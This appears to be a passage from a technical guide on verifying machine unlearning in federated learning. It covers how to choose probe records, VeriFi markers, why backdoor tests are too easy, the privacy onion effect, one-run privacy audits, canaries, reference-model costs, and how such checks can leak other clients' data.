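These correlations cover the whole training set, but a tester cares mostly about the top few percent. If the proxy and the memorisation score were both normally distributed, a rank correlation of 0.80 would mean that about half of the proxy's top 5% belonged to the true top 5%. Real scores are more skewed, so this is only a rough guide. A ranking that is half right is still useful. If half of the records at the top of the list remain memorised, 20 probes drawn from there have about a one in a million chance of missing them all, compared with 36% for random probes.

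Different proxies can pick out different records, so a tester may want to use more than one. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) points out that the proxies' raw values are on different scales and not comparable. The tester should therefore combine rankings, for example by taking the records near the top of any list.

It is less clear which proxy best predicts how hard an example is to unlearn. *Scalability of Memorization-Based Machine Unlearning* also used proxies to split a forget set into three parts and unlearn them in turn. Holdout retraining gave the best results on CIFAR-10, mostly better than the memorisation score itself. But each proxy selected its own 3,000 images to delete, so the proxies were compared on different unlearning problems.

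### The examples most exposed to a membership test

A tester can also run a membership test on the original model and probe the records that the test detects most easily. This can find photos that the memorisation score misses because their only trace is the model's extra confidence on them.

This approach requires reference models. Also, if the same test is used to choose the probes and to check them, anything it can't detect, such as traces in the model's internal features, will be missed in both steps.

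Near-duplicates are another problem, because removing one copy has less effect while the other remains in the training data. For the five CIFAR-10 images most affected by this, Carlini and colleagues found that removing one or two duplicates raised the accuracy of a membership test by an average of 21 percentage points. When a client deletes both copies, the test has to distinguish models trained on two copies from models trained on neither, which is easier than detecting a single copy. Duplicates that the client deletes together therefore make good probes even if each one scores low individually, so the client should score them as one unit.

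### VeriFi's markers

In *VERIFI* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022), the client strengthens the evidence before leaving by choosing some of its records as markers, training its local model further on them and uploading the result. It then asks the server to unlearn its data and checks how the global model performs on the markers over the next few rounds.

They proposed two ways to choose markers from the client's own records:

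- **Forgettable memory.** The client tracks its loss on each record over several rounds and picks the 10% of records whose loss varied most. Training on these markers makes the loss steadier, and effective unlearning should make it vary again.
- **Erroneous memory.** The client takes the 10% of records with the highest loss and keeps only those from the most common class among them. It gives them all the wrong label that its model most often predicts for them. In a test with handwritten digits, the markers were 7s that the model mostly read as 2s, so the client labelled them "2". Training lowers the loss on the false labels, and effective unlearning should raise it.

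In the CIFAR-10 experiment, each of the 100 clients held 500 images, so 10% was 50 images. Only the images among those 50 that belonged to one class would be erroneous-memory markers.

Gao and colleagues tested seven unlearning methods on seven datasets. They considered four of the methods strong: retraining from scratch, retraining from a saved checkpoint, adding noise to the client's update, and their own method, which shrinks that update. The other three subtract the client's past updates. Without markers, measurements on all the client's data gave a clear signal only for retraining and adding noise. Erroneous-memory markers worked best, separating the four strong methods from the other three on every dataset. Forgettable-memory markers ranked second, but on MNIST they could not clearly distinguish the effects of checkpoint retraining from those of the shrinking method.

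This evidence is partly circular. Gao and colleagues assumed that their own unlearning method was stronger than the three subtraction methods, and judged the markers by whether their results fit that assumption. They then used the best markers to confirm the methods' ranking. Only retraining from scratch can be considered strong without such an assumption.

They call both kinds of marker non-invasive because the client adds no outside data, but the markers still make the shared model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, erroneous-memory markers lowered its final accuracy by 2.82 points and forgettable-memory markers by 2.73, compared with 0.53 for a backdoor.

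The extra training also makes markers unlike the client's other records. Gao and colleagues found that the model's performance on the markers and on the rest of the client's data changed together around the time of unlearning. But they tested this with full retraining, which removes everything at once. A method that needs less computation might erase the fresh, artificially strong memory of the markers and leave older traces in place. A client can avoid this problem by selecting records by the same rules but leaving out the false labels and extra training. These natural markers give a weaker signal, but they better represent the rest of the client's data.

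### Why a backdoor is too easy a test

A backdoor is a planted trigger pattern that the model learns to associate with a chosen label. For example, a client might add a white square to some of its photos and label them all "aeroplane". A model retrained without those photos should not learn this association, which makes a positive result hard to dismiss. Suppose retrained models label 10% of photos with the square as aeroplanes, and the unlearned model does so for 12 out of 20. If the predictions were independent, chance would produce a result that extreme less than once in ten million tries.

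A backdoor can disappear without any real unlearning. Wei and colleagues trained two CIFAR-10 models with ten clients each. One client trained on ordinary images for the first model and backdoored images for the second. After that client left, they just continued training each model on the other clients' data. The backdoor faded quickly, while accuracy on the ordinary images fell only slightly. The other clients' photos are consistent with most of the ordinary labels but not with the planted one. A server could therefore pass a backdoor test by continuing normal training.

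The figures from Gao and colleagues fit this explanation. On CIFAR-10, the global model assigned 84.8% of the backdoored images to the chosen class before unlearning. When the client left and the server did not unlearn its data, that share fell to 30.4% by the end of training. In another experiment without unlearning, accuracy on a departed client's ordinary images rose from 77.8% to 85%.

Backdoors don't always fade that much. On MNIST, the model still put 58.17% of the backdoored images in the chosen class without unlearning, and between 56% and 60% after each of the three subtraction methods. A surviving backdoor is good evidence that unlearning failed, but it also leaves the other clients with a model that anyone who knows the pattern can exploit. If the backdoor is missing, that is only weak evidence of success, because the client may never have managed to plant it, as happened on four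 of the seven datasets.

Erroneous-memory markers may have the same weakness, because other clients' correctly labelled 7s contradict a 7 labelled "2". But nothing in the other training data contradicted the random strings in the translation experiment, and they took more steps to unlearn than ordinary sentences. How hard a planted marker is to remove seems to depend on whether the remaining data contradict it, so markers are a poor guide to how hard the client's ordinary records are to remove.

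### Deleting some examples exposes others

Probes also go out of date because removing some examples can expose others. Carlini and colleagues called this the privacy onion effect after they removed the 5,000 most exposed CIFAR-10 images and found that others became easier to detect.

They compare the effect to a support vector machine, a simple classifier whose boundary between classes depends only on the training examples closest to it. If someone removes those examples and retrains the classifier, the boundary depends on the next closest ones. Something similar could happen if a federation's training data also include a photo of a hairless cat on a cushion. After the photo of the hairless cat in the jumper is removed, the cushion photo may be the model's only example of a hairless cat.

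Carlini and colleagues tested several other explanations. Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect on exposure, so the smaller dataset was not the cause. To test whether removing unusual images frees capacity for the model to memorise others, they replaced the removed images with 5,000 randomly labelled CIFAR-100 images, which should have used up any spare capacity. The remaining CIFAR-10 images were still as exposed as they had been without the replacements.

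The effect is mostly local. For the ten images whose exposure rose most, excluding those with duplicates, removing all 5,000 raised the test's accuracy from 71% to 90%. Removing just 25 influential images for each one raised it to 82%. Doing the same for ten random images raised accuracy only from 67% to 71%. A tester should therefore look for new exposure among the retained records that most resemble the deleted ones. These models were all retrained from scratch, so the effect can occur even after perfect unlearning. An increase in exposure counts against an unlearning method only if it exceeds the increase after retraining.

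Rankings by memorisation proxies change too. *Scalability of Memorization-Based Machine Unlearning* recalculated a proxy after each of five deletions of 3,000 images and measured how unevenly its values were distributed, using the Gini coefficient. This is 0 when every image has the same value and approaches 1 when a few images account for nearly all of the total. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 0.788 to 0.642 with one unlearning procedure and to 0.723 with another, as the most memorised images were removed. The five deletions took out a third of the training set, far more than most operators would delete. Even so, a client should rank its records again after each deletion.

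### A probe set for a client with 5,000 records

Suppose a hospital holds 5,000 scans and has to delete 1,000 because patients have withdrawn their consent. A reasonable set of 200 probes would be:

| Probes | Number | What they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted scans that a proxy ranks as most memorised | 50 | Surviving memorisation |
| Other deleted scans most exposed to a membership test | 30 | Changes in confidence that leave the answer the same |
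| Deleted scans chosen at random | 60 | How common failures are, and damage to ordinary scans |
| Retained scans most similar to the deleted ones | 40 | New exposure and local damage |
| Retained scans chosen at random | 20 | General damage to the model |

These proportions are a matter of judgement. Most of the deleted probes are scans chosen for memorisation or exposure, because their traces are the most likely to survive. Fifty scans make up the top 5% of the forget set, the same share as the top band in grouped memorisation evaluation. The 30 exposed scans cover a different kind of trace, and the hospital could move them to the first group if it cannot train reference models.

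If 60 random scans all pass, and the test catches every failure, the hospital can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence. It should draw them from all 1,000 deleted scans, even if a few are already in another group, because leaving those out would bias the estimate. The retained probes include more scans similar to the deleted ones than random scans, because the onion effect mostly affects similar scans. If the random retained scans change just as much, unlearning has probably damaged the model as a whole.

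The set contains no backdoors or false labels, because planting them would make the shared model less reliable for other hospitals and reveal little about real patients' scans.

The hospital should choose its probes before the deletion, while it still has the original model, and report each group's results separately, because a pooled average would depend on how many probes each group contains. At a 1% false-positive rate, the 140 deleted probes would produce one or two false alarms on average even after perfect unlearning, so for a claim about particular patients, the hospital should rely on a few scans named in advance. After a later deletion, it should choose new probes and test the old ones again.

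If the hospital left the federation and deleted all 5,000 scans, the top 5% would grow to 250 scans, and other clients would have to test the retained examples. The random group could stay at 60 because its precision depends on the number of probes and very little on the size of the forget set.

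## How can the tests be run when the records stay with the clients?

No single party in a federation has everything needed to test forgetting. A hospital that leaves still has the scans the model is meant to forget. The other hospitals hold the retain set between them. The server has the global models and perhaps the clients' past updates, but no scans.

| Check | Models it needs | Records it needs |
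|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the forget set | Unlearned and retrained | Forget set; retain set for retraining |
| Grouped memorisation evaluation | Original, unlearned and several retrained | Forget set; retain set for retraining |
| Population membership test | Unlearned | Forget set and similar records that never entered training |
| Per-example test such as U-LiRA | Unlearned and many reference models | Forget set and retain set |
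| New exposure of retained records | Unlearned and retrained | The remaining clients' own records |

The departing hospital can run the population test as soon as it has the unlearned model, if it kept some similar scans out of training. The other checks require retrained or reference models, which the remaining clients have to help train. U-LiRA also requires half of its reference models to be trained on the probes and then made to unlearn them, so a hospital that had just asked for its scans to be removed would have to put them back into training dozens of times.

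### What secure aggregation and absent clients take away

Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot use methods such as FedEraser that rely on stored updates from each client. It also cannot inspect a client's local model for traces of particular records. Turning the protocol off for the deletion would expose each client's updates again, and Ng and colleagues say that it must stay active during unlearning and recovery. Secure aggregation does not hide the global model, so a client can still test it.

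Partial participation adds randomness. If the server picks a tenth of the clients in each of 100 rounds, it picks a given client about 10 times on average, but 5 or 15 times would not be unusual. The reference models have to be trained with the same selection rule, or they will not show how much properly retrained models differ from one another.

Clients that have gone offline are a bigger problem. If two of the nine remaining hospitals have closed, the reference models lack three hospitals' scans, while the unlearned model should lack only the departing hospital's. The unlearned model may then do better on the deleted scans only because it learned from the two closed hospitals. The departing hospital can estimate this effect with scans that no model trained on. If the unlearned model beats the reference models by six points on those scans and by seven on the deleted ones, most of the seven-point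 difference is unrelated to the deletion.

### Scoring the records locally

Since the records cannot go to the server, the models have to go to the client. A workable protocol has six steps:

1. Before the deletion, the client chooses its probes, sets aside similar records that never entered training, and fixes the score cut-offs that will define its groups.
2. The server and the remaining clients train the reference models from new random parameters, following the original training rules but without the forget set.
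3. The server sends the client the original, unlearned and reference models.
4. The client runs every probe through every model on its own machine and records the probability that each gives to the correct label.
5. The client sorts the probes with some of the reference models and uses the others for comparison.
6. The client returns one number for each group.

That number could be how many probes the unlearned model gets right, minus the average for the reference models. The client can add random noise to it to protect individual records. The usual standard is differential privacy, under which one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$, for a parameter $\varepsilon$.

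Adding or removing one probe changes the returned number by at most 1, so Laplace noise with a scale of 1 gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 images, or 0.6 percentage points in a group of 250. That would hardly affect the finding that FedAU was still about 59 points too high in its top band. Returning a separate count for each of five models would require five times as much noise for the same protection. The cut-offs have to be fixed because one extra probe could push others into different groups if the client grouped probes by rank.

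The protocol assumes that the server sends the real models, that the reference models never trained on the forget set, and that the client still has the deleted records and reports its results honestly.

### What the reference models cost

Take a ResNet-18, a common image classifier that occupies about 45 MB, with nine remaining clients that all take part in 100 rounds. Each client downloads and uploads the model once per round, so one retraining moves

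$$45\ \text{MB} \times 9 \times 100 \times 2 = 81\ \text{GB}.$$

| Reference models | Total traffic | Traffic per client |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 GB | 9 GB |
| 3 | 243 GB | 27 GB |
| 128 | About 10 TB | About 1.2 TB |

Sending the finished models (the original, the unlearned model and three reference models) to the departing client adds only 225 MB. If half of the 128 models also trained on the departing client's data, as U-LiRA requires, the total would rise to about 11 TB before any unlearning.

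Hospitals with fast connections could manage three retrainings, but a federation of phones might struggle with one. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters (about 16 MB) for 2,048 rounds, with 167 clients per round. By the same calculation, one such run would transfer about 11 TB.

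Time also limits how many training runs a test can use. Andrew and colleagues say that federated training can take days or weeks. Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* that the GDPR normally gives an operator one month to act on an erasure request, with up to two more for complex cases. If each run took two days, three runs in sequence would fit within the month, but 128 would take more than eight months.

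A more basic objection to training reference models for a routine check is that an operator that has trained even one could simply deploy it, since it never saw the deleted records. Comparisons with several retrained models therefore make most sense in research on unlearning methods, which tests whether a method that needs less computation than retraining works. An operator with many deletions could also check its method by retraining after a small random sample of them, chosen only once unlearning is complete.

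Another possibility is to make exact unlearning more efficient. In *Communication Efficient and Provable Federated Unlearning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed a training algorithm that uses only some clients and some of their records in each round and saves its intermediate states. Most requests to delete a record need no retraining, because the saved run is also a valid result of training without that record. The remaining fraction, $\rho_S$, triggers retraining. Retraining less often weakens the guarantee on training error, because the error bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\rho_S}$. Retraining a quarter as often doubles the bound.

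### Keeping a record to test its deletion

Someone has to keep a deleted record to test whether the model has forgotten it. A hospital that leaves a federation but still needs its scans to treat patients can keep them without difficulty, but keeping a scan is awkward when the patient has asked the hospital to erase it altogether.

The hospital has to finish unlearning and test the result before it erases the scan, because it can't compute the unlearned model's score without the scan. Saving the scan's scores from the original model doesn't remove this need. Whether the hospital may keep the scan for that long is a legal question, and the one-month limit leaves little time for training reference models. After erasing the scan, the hospital can't repeat the test on a later version of the model.

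The patient could keep a copy but would also need access to the models and a way to run them. The hospital could also ask some patients for permission to keep their scans solely for testing. Results from those scans would apply to the other deleted scans only if the patients who agreed were similar to those who refused. A new scan that resembles the deleted one would be a poor substitute, as Baluta and colleagues found with translated sentences.

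### Checkpoints from before the client joined

If a client joined after round 60, the global model saved at round 60 was trained without its records. Training that model for the remaining 40 rounds with the other nine clients takes about 32 GB of traffic, compared with 81 GB for retraining from scratch. Models started from the same checkpoint will probably differ less than models retrained from scratch, so they may understate the normal variation. This approach saves no traffic if the client joined in the first round.

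The checkpoint is also useful without further training. Suppose the average log-odds for the correct label have risen since round 60 by 0.6 on scans the client kept out of training, but by 1.5 on the deleted scans. General improvement would explain a rise of about 0.6 in both groups. If the two groups are alike, the other 0.9 suggests that the unlearned model still has traces of the deleted scans.

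### Recording confidence during training

A client can also collect evidence while the original model is training. Chang, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Privacy Auditing in Federated Learning*, record how the model's confidence in each example's correct label changes from round to round and fit a straight line to it. If $c_u$ is the confidence in round $u$, the slope after $t$ rounds is

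$$b_t = \frac{\sum_{u=1}^{t}(u-\bar u)c_u}{\sum_{u=1}^{t}(u-\bar u)^2},$$

where $\bar u$ is the average round number. Confidence tends to rise faster for training examples than for held-out ones, so a steep slope suggests membership.

On CIFAR-100, this test identified 54.4% of members from the clients' local models at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 15.2% for the best existing attack tried. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, it identified 43.2% from the local models and 27.16% from the global model, the one other clients see. The models overfitted badly, with 100% accuracy on training images and 34% on test images. On an easy medical dataset where accuracy was 100% on both, the test was hardly better than guessing.

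The method adds little computation because clients usually measure performance on their own data anyway. It added about 1.2 seconds to each round, compared with 2.3 seconds for local training. Setting the threshold requires enough held-out records. On CIFAR-10, 500 images worked nearly as well as 5,000, but 100 were too few.

The client can use the slope to choose probes with little extra work. It can pick the records with the steepest slopes, then check whether the unlearned model's outputs on them resemble its outputs on the client's held-out records. The slope alone cannot show whether unlearning worked, because a deletion does not change the confidence that the client recorded earlier.

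### Training reference models on one client's data

A client can train reference models without help from the others, but these models may behave very differently from the global model. Chang and colleagues give the example of a client that has only pictures of trucks while the others have pictures of dogs. A model trained only on trucks is a poor guide to how the global model would respond to a truck picture it was not trained on.

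Their remedy is to train each reference model partly on the client's data and partly to imitate the global model's outputs. They trained 16 such models, including each example in the training data of half of them, and compared the slopes from the two halves. This raised the detection rate on CIFAR-100 from 54.4% to 62.6%, again for local models and at a 1% false-positive rate. The method took about 94 seconds of computation per round, roughly 40 times as long as local training.

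Imitation could also hide a failure to unlearn. The original model trained on the deleted record, so a reference model that imitates it may pick up some of the record's influence even if the client leaves the record out. A reference model that imitates the unlearned model could pick up whatever traces remain in it. Either effect would make the "never trained" models look too much like the model under test. Chang and colleagues studied membership during training and did not test for this.

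### Holding out random probes before training

A client can avoid reference models if it prepares before training starts. It picks 200 records and tosses a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it in training. After training, the client asks for the included records to be unlearned, then tries to tell from the unlearned model which of the 200 they were.

Choosing which records to include by coin toss prevents systematic differences between the included and excluded groups. In a related criticism, *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) argues that existing audits "fundamentally fail to properly select the audited samples". If unlearning matches retraining without any of the probes, the unlearned model contains no information about the tosses, so each guess about whether a record was included has a 50% chance of being right.

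The client might guess that the 100 records with the highest confidence were included and the other 100 were not. Random guessing would get 113 or more of the 200 right only about 4% of the time. An unusually low number of correct guesses would suggest excessive forgetting.

The client must not use the original model's scores to make these guesses, because that model trained on the included records and its scores can reveal the coin tosses even after perfect unlearning. The client can safely use a checkpoint from before it joined to help allow for some records being easier than others.

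This test provides little evidence about any one photo, because each photo is either included or excluded, never both. It can also miss a small number of failures. If the model has retained 5 of 100 included records and treats the other 95 like unseen ones, the expected number of correct guesses rises only from 100 to just under 103. Guessing on only the ten highest-scoring records would work better. If the five retained records are among them, the client should get about 7.4 of the ten right, instead of the 5 expected by chance.

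A hospital can't know in advance which patients will ask for deletion, so it would have to spread its probes across all its scans. If it used 500 of its 5,000 scans as probes and randomly kept about half of them out of training, it would lose about 250 scans, or 5% of its training data. If 1,000 scans were later deleted, only about 100 would be probes, and roughly half of those would have been in training, so the test would be fairly small.

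### One-run privacy auditing

The idea of testing many coin tosses at once comes from research on differential privacy. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed that an auditor can get a valid result from one training run instead of hundreds. The auditor scores every randomised example, guesses "included" for the highest scores and "excluded" for the lowest, and may skip the rest.

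If training satisfies differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, and the small failure probability that the full definition allows is zero, the number of correct guesses $W$ out of $r$ obeys

$$\Pr[W \ge v] \le \Pr\left[\mathrm{Binomial}\left(r,\frac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1}\right) \ge v\right].$$

For example, 75 correct guesses out of 100 rule out any $\varepsilon$ below about 0.7 with 95% confidence, because a smaller $\varepsilon$ would make that many correct guesses too unlikely.

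Steinke and colleagues showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 1.8 for a CIFAR-10 model whose theoretical limit was 4. An attacker could guess correctly whether an example was included at most 86% of the time if $\varepsilon$ were 1.8, and at most 98% if it were 4. Their auditor could see the model throughout training. The inserted examples lowered accuracy by less than 5%.

Later work has tried to explain and narrow such gaps. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the original bound is not tight even for an algorithm that simply adds Gaussian noise, and asks whether adding more test examples would keep improving it. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) combines the examples' scores into a total that approximately follows a normal distribution, instead of reducing each score to a guess.

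### Applying one-run auditing to unlearning

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo adapted the method to deletion in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026). They included a random half of the candidate records in training, unlearned that half, and then used the unlearned model to guess which records were in it. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the unlearned model can differ from a model produced without the forget set, for any choice of forget set.

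This audit still needs repeated training. For ordinary unlearning methods, it used 50 runs to learn how each example's scores behave and 10 to test the guesses. In the ten-client example, 60 runs would transfer about 5.4 TB of data, so this audit is also a tool for research rather than routine checks.

With 4,500 candidate images from CIFAR-100, gradient ascent and further training on the retain set both gave lower bounds of around 80. A method that adjusts parameters according to the curvature of the loss gave 142.5. That method's mathematical guarantee holds only for losses simpler than a neural network's. These bounds cover the deletion of thousands of images at once, so they can't be compared with the 1.8 that Steinke and colleagues found for single examples.

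Methods with guarantees that do apply to neural networks gave bounds near zero, but this is limited evidence that they succeeded. To test one of them, model clipping, the auditor guessed which three of six large batches had been included in each of 100 runs. By the paper's formula, guessing correctly every time would have given a bound of only about 3.2. The audit also found nothing when Sarmasarkar and colleagues weakened the guarantee to an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, and they ask how much of the gap between the guarantee and the measured bound comes from the auditor's limits.

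Results from one dataset may not carry over to another, either. Gradient ascent was almost undetectable on a Shakespeare text dataset, with a bound of 0.17, compared with around 80 on CIFAR-100. An operator who chooses a method from published research should therefore look for tests on similar data.

### Canary clients and canary examples

A canary is an artificial contribution that an auditor adds to training and looks for later. Andrew and colleagues designed a version for federated learning in which whole clients are canaries. Each canary client returns the same random update whenever the server selects it. After training, the auditor measures the cosine similarity between each random update and the final model.

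This needs no held-out canaries, because the distribution of cosine similarities for updates that never took part can be derived from geometry. In a model with $d$ parameters, it is close to normal, with a mean of 0 and a variance of $1/d$. For 4.1 million parameters, the standard deviation is about 0.0005, so a similarity of 0.002 would be four standard deviations above the mean.

Adding 1,000 canary clients to about 341,000 real ones lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Without privacy noise, the estimated $\varepsilon$ was 4.60 for an attacker who saw only the final model and 45,800 for one who saw every round's change. The difference suggests that a record can be much easier to detect from the training history than from the final model, although these estimates are not guaranteed bounds. Deleting a record from the current model does not change the copies of older models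 that clients have kept.

To test unlearning, an operator could delete half the canary clients and check whether their similarities fell to the level expected by chance. But this would test the removal of whole clients, and their random updates may fade differently from updates based on real photos.

*CANIFE* (2022) comes closer to testing single examples. A client uses public data to imitate the other clients and crafts a sample that produces a very unusual update to the current global model. The client then looks for that update in the round's noisy total. This test measures what one round of training reveals, not whether a later deletion removed the sample from the final model. Like the planted markers in VeriFi, the crafted sample may also poorly predict how the model forgets ordinary records.

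### When nobody randomised the records

Most existing models were trained without coin tosses to set up a later test. *TAPE* (2025) lists four earlier audits, including VeriFi, that must begin before the original training and rely on marked samples. Its own method works on genuine records and needs access only to the unlearning process. It compares the outputs of the original and unlearned models. A difference shows that the operator did something, but not that the unlearning was complete, since incomplete unlearning also changes the outputs.

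A client that randomly split its records into training and validation sets can use the validation records as the excluded probes, even if it hadn't planned an audit. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* that existing one-run audits apply directly when the two sets come from the same distribution.

Differences between the training records and the comparison records can be mistaken for memorization. Cebere and colleagues imagine a model whose output never depends on its training data. If the known members are books from before 2020 and the non-members are books from after 2023, an auditor can tell them apart by their vocabulary and wrongly conclude that the model leaks its training data. A hospital would have the same problem if it compared deleted scans with newer ones from a different scanner.

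Their correction starts with a propensity score, the probability that a record was in the training data given only its own features. An auditor estimates it without using the model under test. If the scanner alone lets the auditor guess membership correctly 70% of the time, a membership test that is right 72% of the time is little evidence of memory.

Cebere and colleagues offer two ways to use these scores. The first estimates how much information the difference between the groups could reveal overall and removes that from the result. This is cautious but can leave little to detect. The second adjusts the guess for each record. Both need some overlap between the groups. If every deleted scan came from the old scanner and every new scan from the new one, no adjustment could separate the effect of the scanner from that of training.

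### What the check can leak

Someone with the models from before and after a deletion can often identify the deleted record, even after retraining, as the TC-UMIA attack showed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had already demonstrated this in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (2020). For one decision-tree model, their attack using both versions reached an AUC of 0.89, while an ordinary membership test had an AUC close to 0.5.

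Chen and colleagues found that the attack failed if the operator released only the model's predicted label or softened its probabilities. Neither defence works against a client that has the whole model, which can compute the original probabilities itself. Training with differential privacy also stopped the attack, and that protection remains when clients receive the parameters.

The departing client already knows its own deleted records, so sending it both models reveals nothing new about them. The danger is to everyone else. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-View Inference Attack*, consider a user who requests a deletion, gets access to both models to check it, and uses them to find out which other records are still in training. For a record $x$ with label $y$, the attack measures the change in confidence,

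$$\Delta(x,y)=p_{\text{unlearned}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{original}}(y\mid x).$$

The model has memorised its retained records, so its confidence in them changes little, while its confidence in records it never saw tends to shift more. The attacker trains similar pairs of models to learn what each looks like, then decides which kind of change the record in question more likely shows.

A departing hospital could use this attack to check whether a patient it had referred elsewhere was in another hospital's training data. Reference models might make the attack more accurate, because each one can reveal more about the same retained records. The server should therefore send no more models than the test needs, and the client should delete them afterwards, although the server cannot easily confirm the deletion.

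*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tries to limit such leaks by separating auditors' internal access from the model's public outputs. One component widens the difference between forgotten and retained examples for auditors to detect, and another hides that difference from ordinary users. But a retrained model would not have the extra difference, so finding it shows that the operator treated the deleted examples differently, not that the model has forgotten them.

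Training the reference models can leak information too, even with secure aggregation. If the server repeated the first round with the same starting model and random choices, but without the departing client, it could subtract one total from the other and recover that client's update. Starting each reference model from new random parameters prevents this direct comparison.

The client's results also need protection. Suppose the client returns each record's scores from five models. A server that has a copy of a particular scan, and suspects the client had it too, can run that copy through the same models. If all five probabilities match to several decimal places, the scan is almost certainly one of the client's records.

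Group counts are safer, but repeated counts can reveal individual results. If a client reports 14 correct answers out of 50, then removes one scan and reports 13 out of 49, the server learns that the model classified that scan correctly. Adding noise to the counts hides the difference, but the protection weakens with every report. Ten reports with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 each have a combined $\varepsilon$ of up to 10. When several clients have deleted records, they can use secure aggregation for the counts as well, so the server sees only the total.

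Adding noise works less well for per-example tests that flag very few records. At a 1% false-positive rate, 50 forgotten probes should produce 0.5 false alarms on average, and noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 would hide the difference between no flags and two. The client can keep the exact results for those probes on its own machine and report only the noisy group totals to the server.

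## How does the way data are spread across clients change the results?

A photo's memorisation score depends on what the other clients hold, so a photo that is memorised in one federation may not be in another. If nobody else in a federation of phone owners has a hairless cat, the photo of the cat in the jumper scores 0.85. If twenty other clients breed hairless cats, models trained without the photo might still label it correctly 93% of the time, and its score would drop to about 0.02.

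The way photos are divided among clients affects how training uses them, and when a whole client leaves, it also determines which photos are removed. If only one photo is deleted, the retain set (the data left after deletion) is the same however the photos were divided. If a client with a random tenth of all the photos leaves, it takes about a tenth of the cat photos with it. If the departing client instead holds most of the cat photos, the remaining clients have few examples from which to learn the class.

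### From a nearly even split to one class per client

Wei and colleagues removed one of ten clients from a CIFAR-10 federation under four ways of splitting the data across clients. They compared retraining from scratch with the simplest unlearning method, continuing to train the original model on the other nine clients' data. The table gives percentage accuracy, with the removed client's images grouped by memorisation score.

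| Split | Model | Top 5% | 5–10% | 10–15% | 15–20% | Other 80% | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha of 10 | Retrained | 7.00 | 13.09 | 19.18 | 31.96 | 92.58 | 78.59 |
| Alpha of 10 | Further training | 100.00 | 99.85 | 99.54 | 98.63 | 99.63 | 78.69 |
| Alpha of 1 | Retrained | 15.07 | 16.15 | 26.05 | 26.67 | 84.27 | 77.46 |
| Alpha of 1 | Further training | 100.00 | 99.62 | 98.98 | 95.51 | 97.63 | 76.73 |
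| Alpha of 0.1 | Retrained | 48.39 | 53.23 | 50.26 | 54.39 | 39.04 | 51.34 |
| Alpha of 0.1 | Further training | 92.79 | 89.79 | 80.75 | 85.53 | 52.44 | 54.54 |
| One class per client | Retrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 13.92 |
| One class per client | Further training | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 16.26 |

At an alpha of 10, which gives a nearly even split, further training removed almost nothing. It left accuracy in the top group at 100%, compared with 7% for retraining, although the two kinds of model were within 0.1 points of each other on test images. The ranking procedure probably made the 7% too low, but the likely correction, to about 10.5%, would barely narrow the 93-point gap. An evaluator can use further training as a control under this split, because a test that passes it is too weak to use on other methods.

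At an alpha of 0.1, the usual pattern disappears. The retrained models got 48% to 54% of the images right in the top four groups but only 39% in the last one, which is supposed to contain the ordinary images. The likely reason is that an image scores zero whether the original and retrained models all get it right or all get it wrong. Models trained on this split reached only about 51% accuracy on test images, so the original model had probably never learned many of the departing client's images, and those ended up in the last group with the easy ones. Evaluators should report the original model's accuracy in each group so that images it never learned aren't mistaken for images that models can still classify using the other clients' data.

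The retrained models also varied much more at this alpha, with a standard deviation of 17.43 points in the top group. FedMemPrune came within 2.96 points of their average, closer than at an alpha of 1 or 10, but the match means little with that much variation. FedMemPrune also affected the remaining clients far less evenly than retraining did, with an unevenness score of 0.267 compared with 0.111.

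When each client held one class, every model scored 0% on the departing client's images. Wei and colleagues conclude that further training is enough to unlearn a client in this case. I would not put much weight on that result, because any model that never outputs the departing client's label scores 0%, and training on nine clients who don't use that label discourages the model from giving it. The models had also learned very little, scoring 14% to 16% on test images when guessing among ten classes gives 10%. The original model may also have scored close to zero on the departing class, in which case there was nothing for the test to detect.

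Testing how quickly a model relearns a deleted class also requires a comparison with a model retrained from scratch without that class. In Chen and Shu's experiments on medical images, three passes over the deleted data restored the class even in the retrained model, because the features it had learned from other classes were still useful. Relearning therefore suggests a leftover trace only if it is faster than in the retrained model.

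### More clients, with less data each

Wei and colleagues also varied the number of clients, again removing one. The table shows the retrained models' accuracy. The ten-client results are those for evenly split data.

| Clients | Images removed | Top 5% | Other 80% | Whole forget set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5,000 | 12.80% | 99.12% | 90.31% | 74.79% |
| 20 | 2,500 | 38.67% | 96.57% | 88.81% | 74.51% |
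| 50 | 1,000 | 50.00% | 90.63% | 84.60% | 74.88% |

Accuracy on test images hardly changed across the three cases, so the remaining data were about equally useful for unseen images in each. This gives little reason to conclude that the remaining clients cover a departing client's data better when there are more of them.

A looser fit to the training data explains the trend better. With ten clients, only about 7% of the retrained models' errors were in the last group. With 50 clients, about half were, as would happen if the original model also got many of those images wrong. Fewer images then have high memorisation scores, so the top 5% includes some with middling scores. Because "top 5%" therefore describes a different degree of memorisation in each federation, comparing federations requires the scores themselves.

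FedMemPrune's gaps in the top group were 7.47, 3.20 and 8.00 points. With 50 clients, the group contained only 50 images, so the 8.00-point gap amounts to four images.

### Did other clients hold the same images?

In all three federations, retrained models do much better on the departing client's images than on test images, the same oddity noted earlier for evenly split data.

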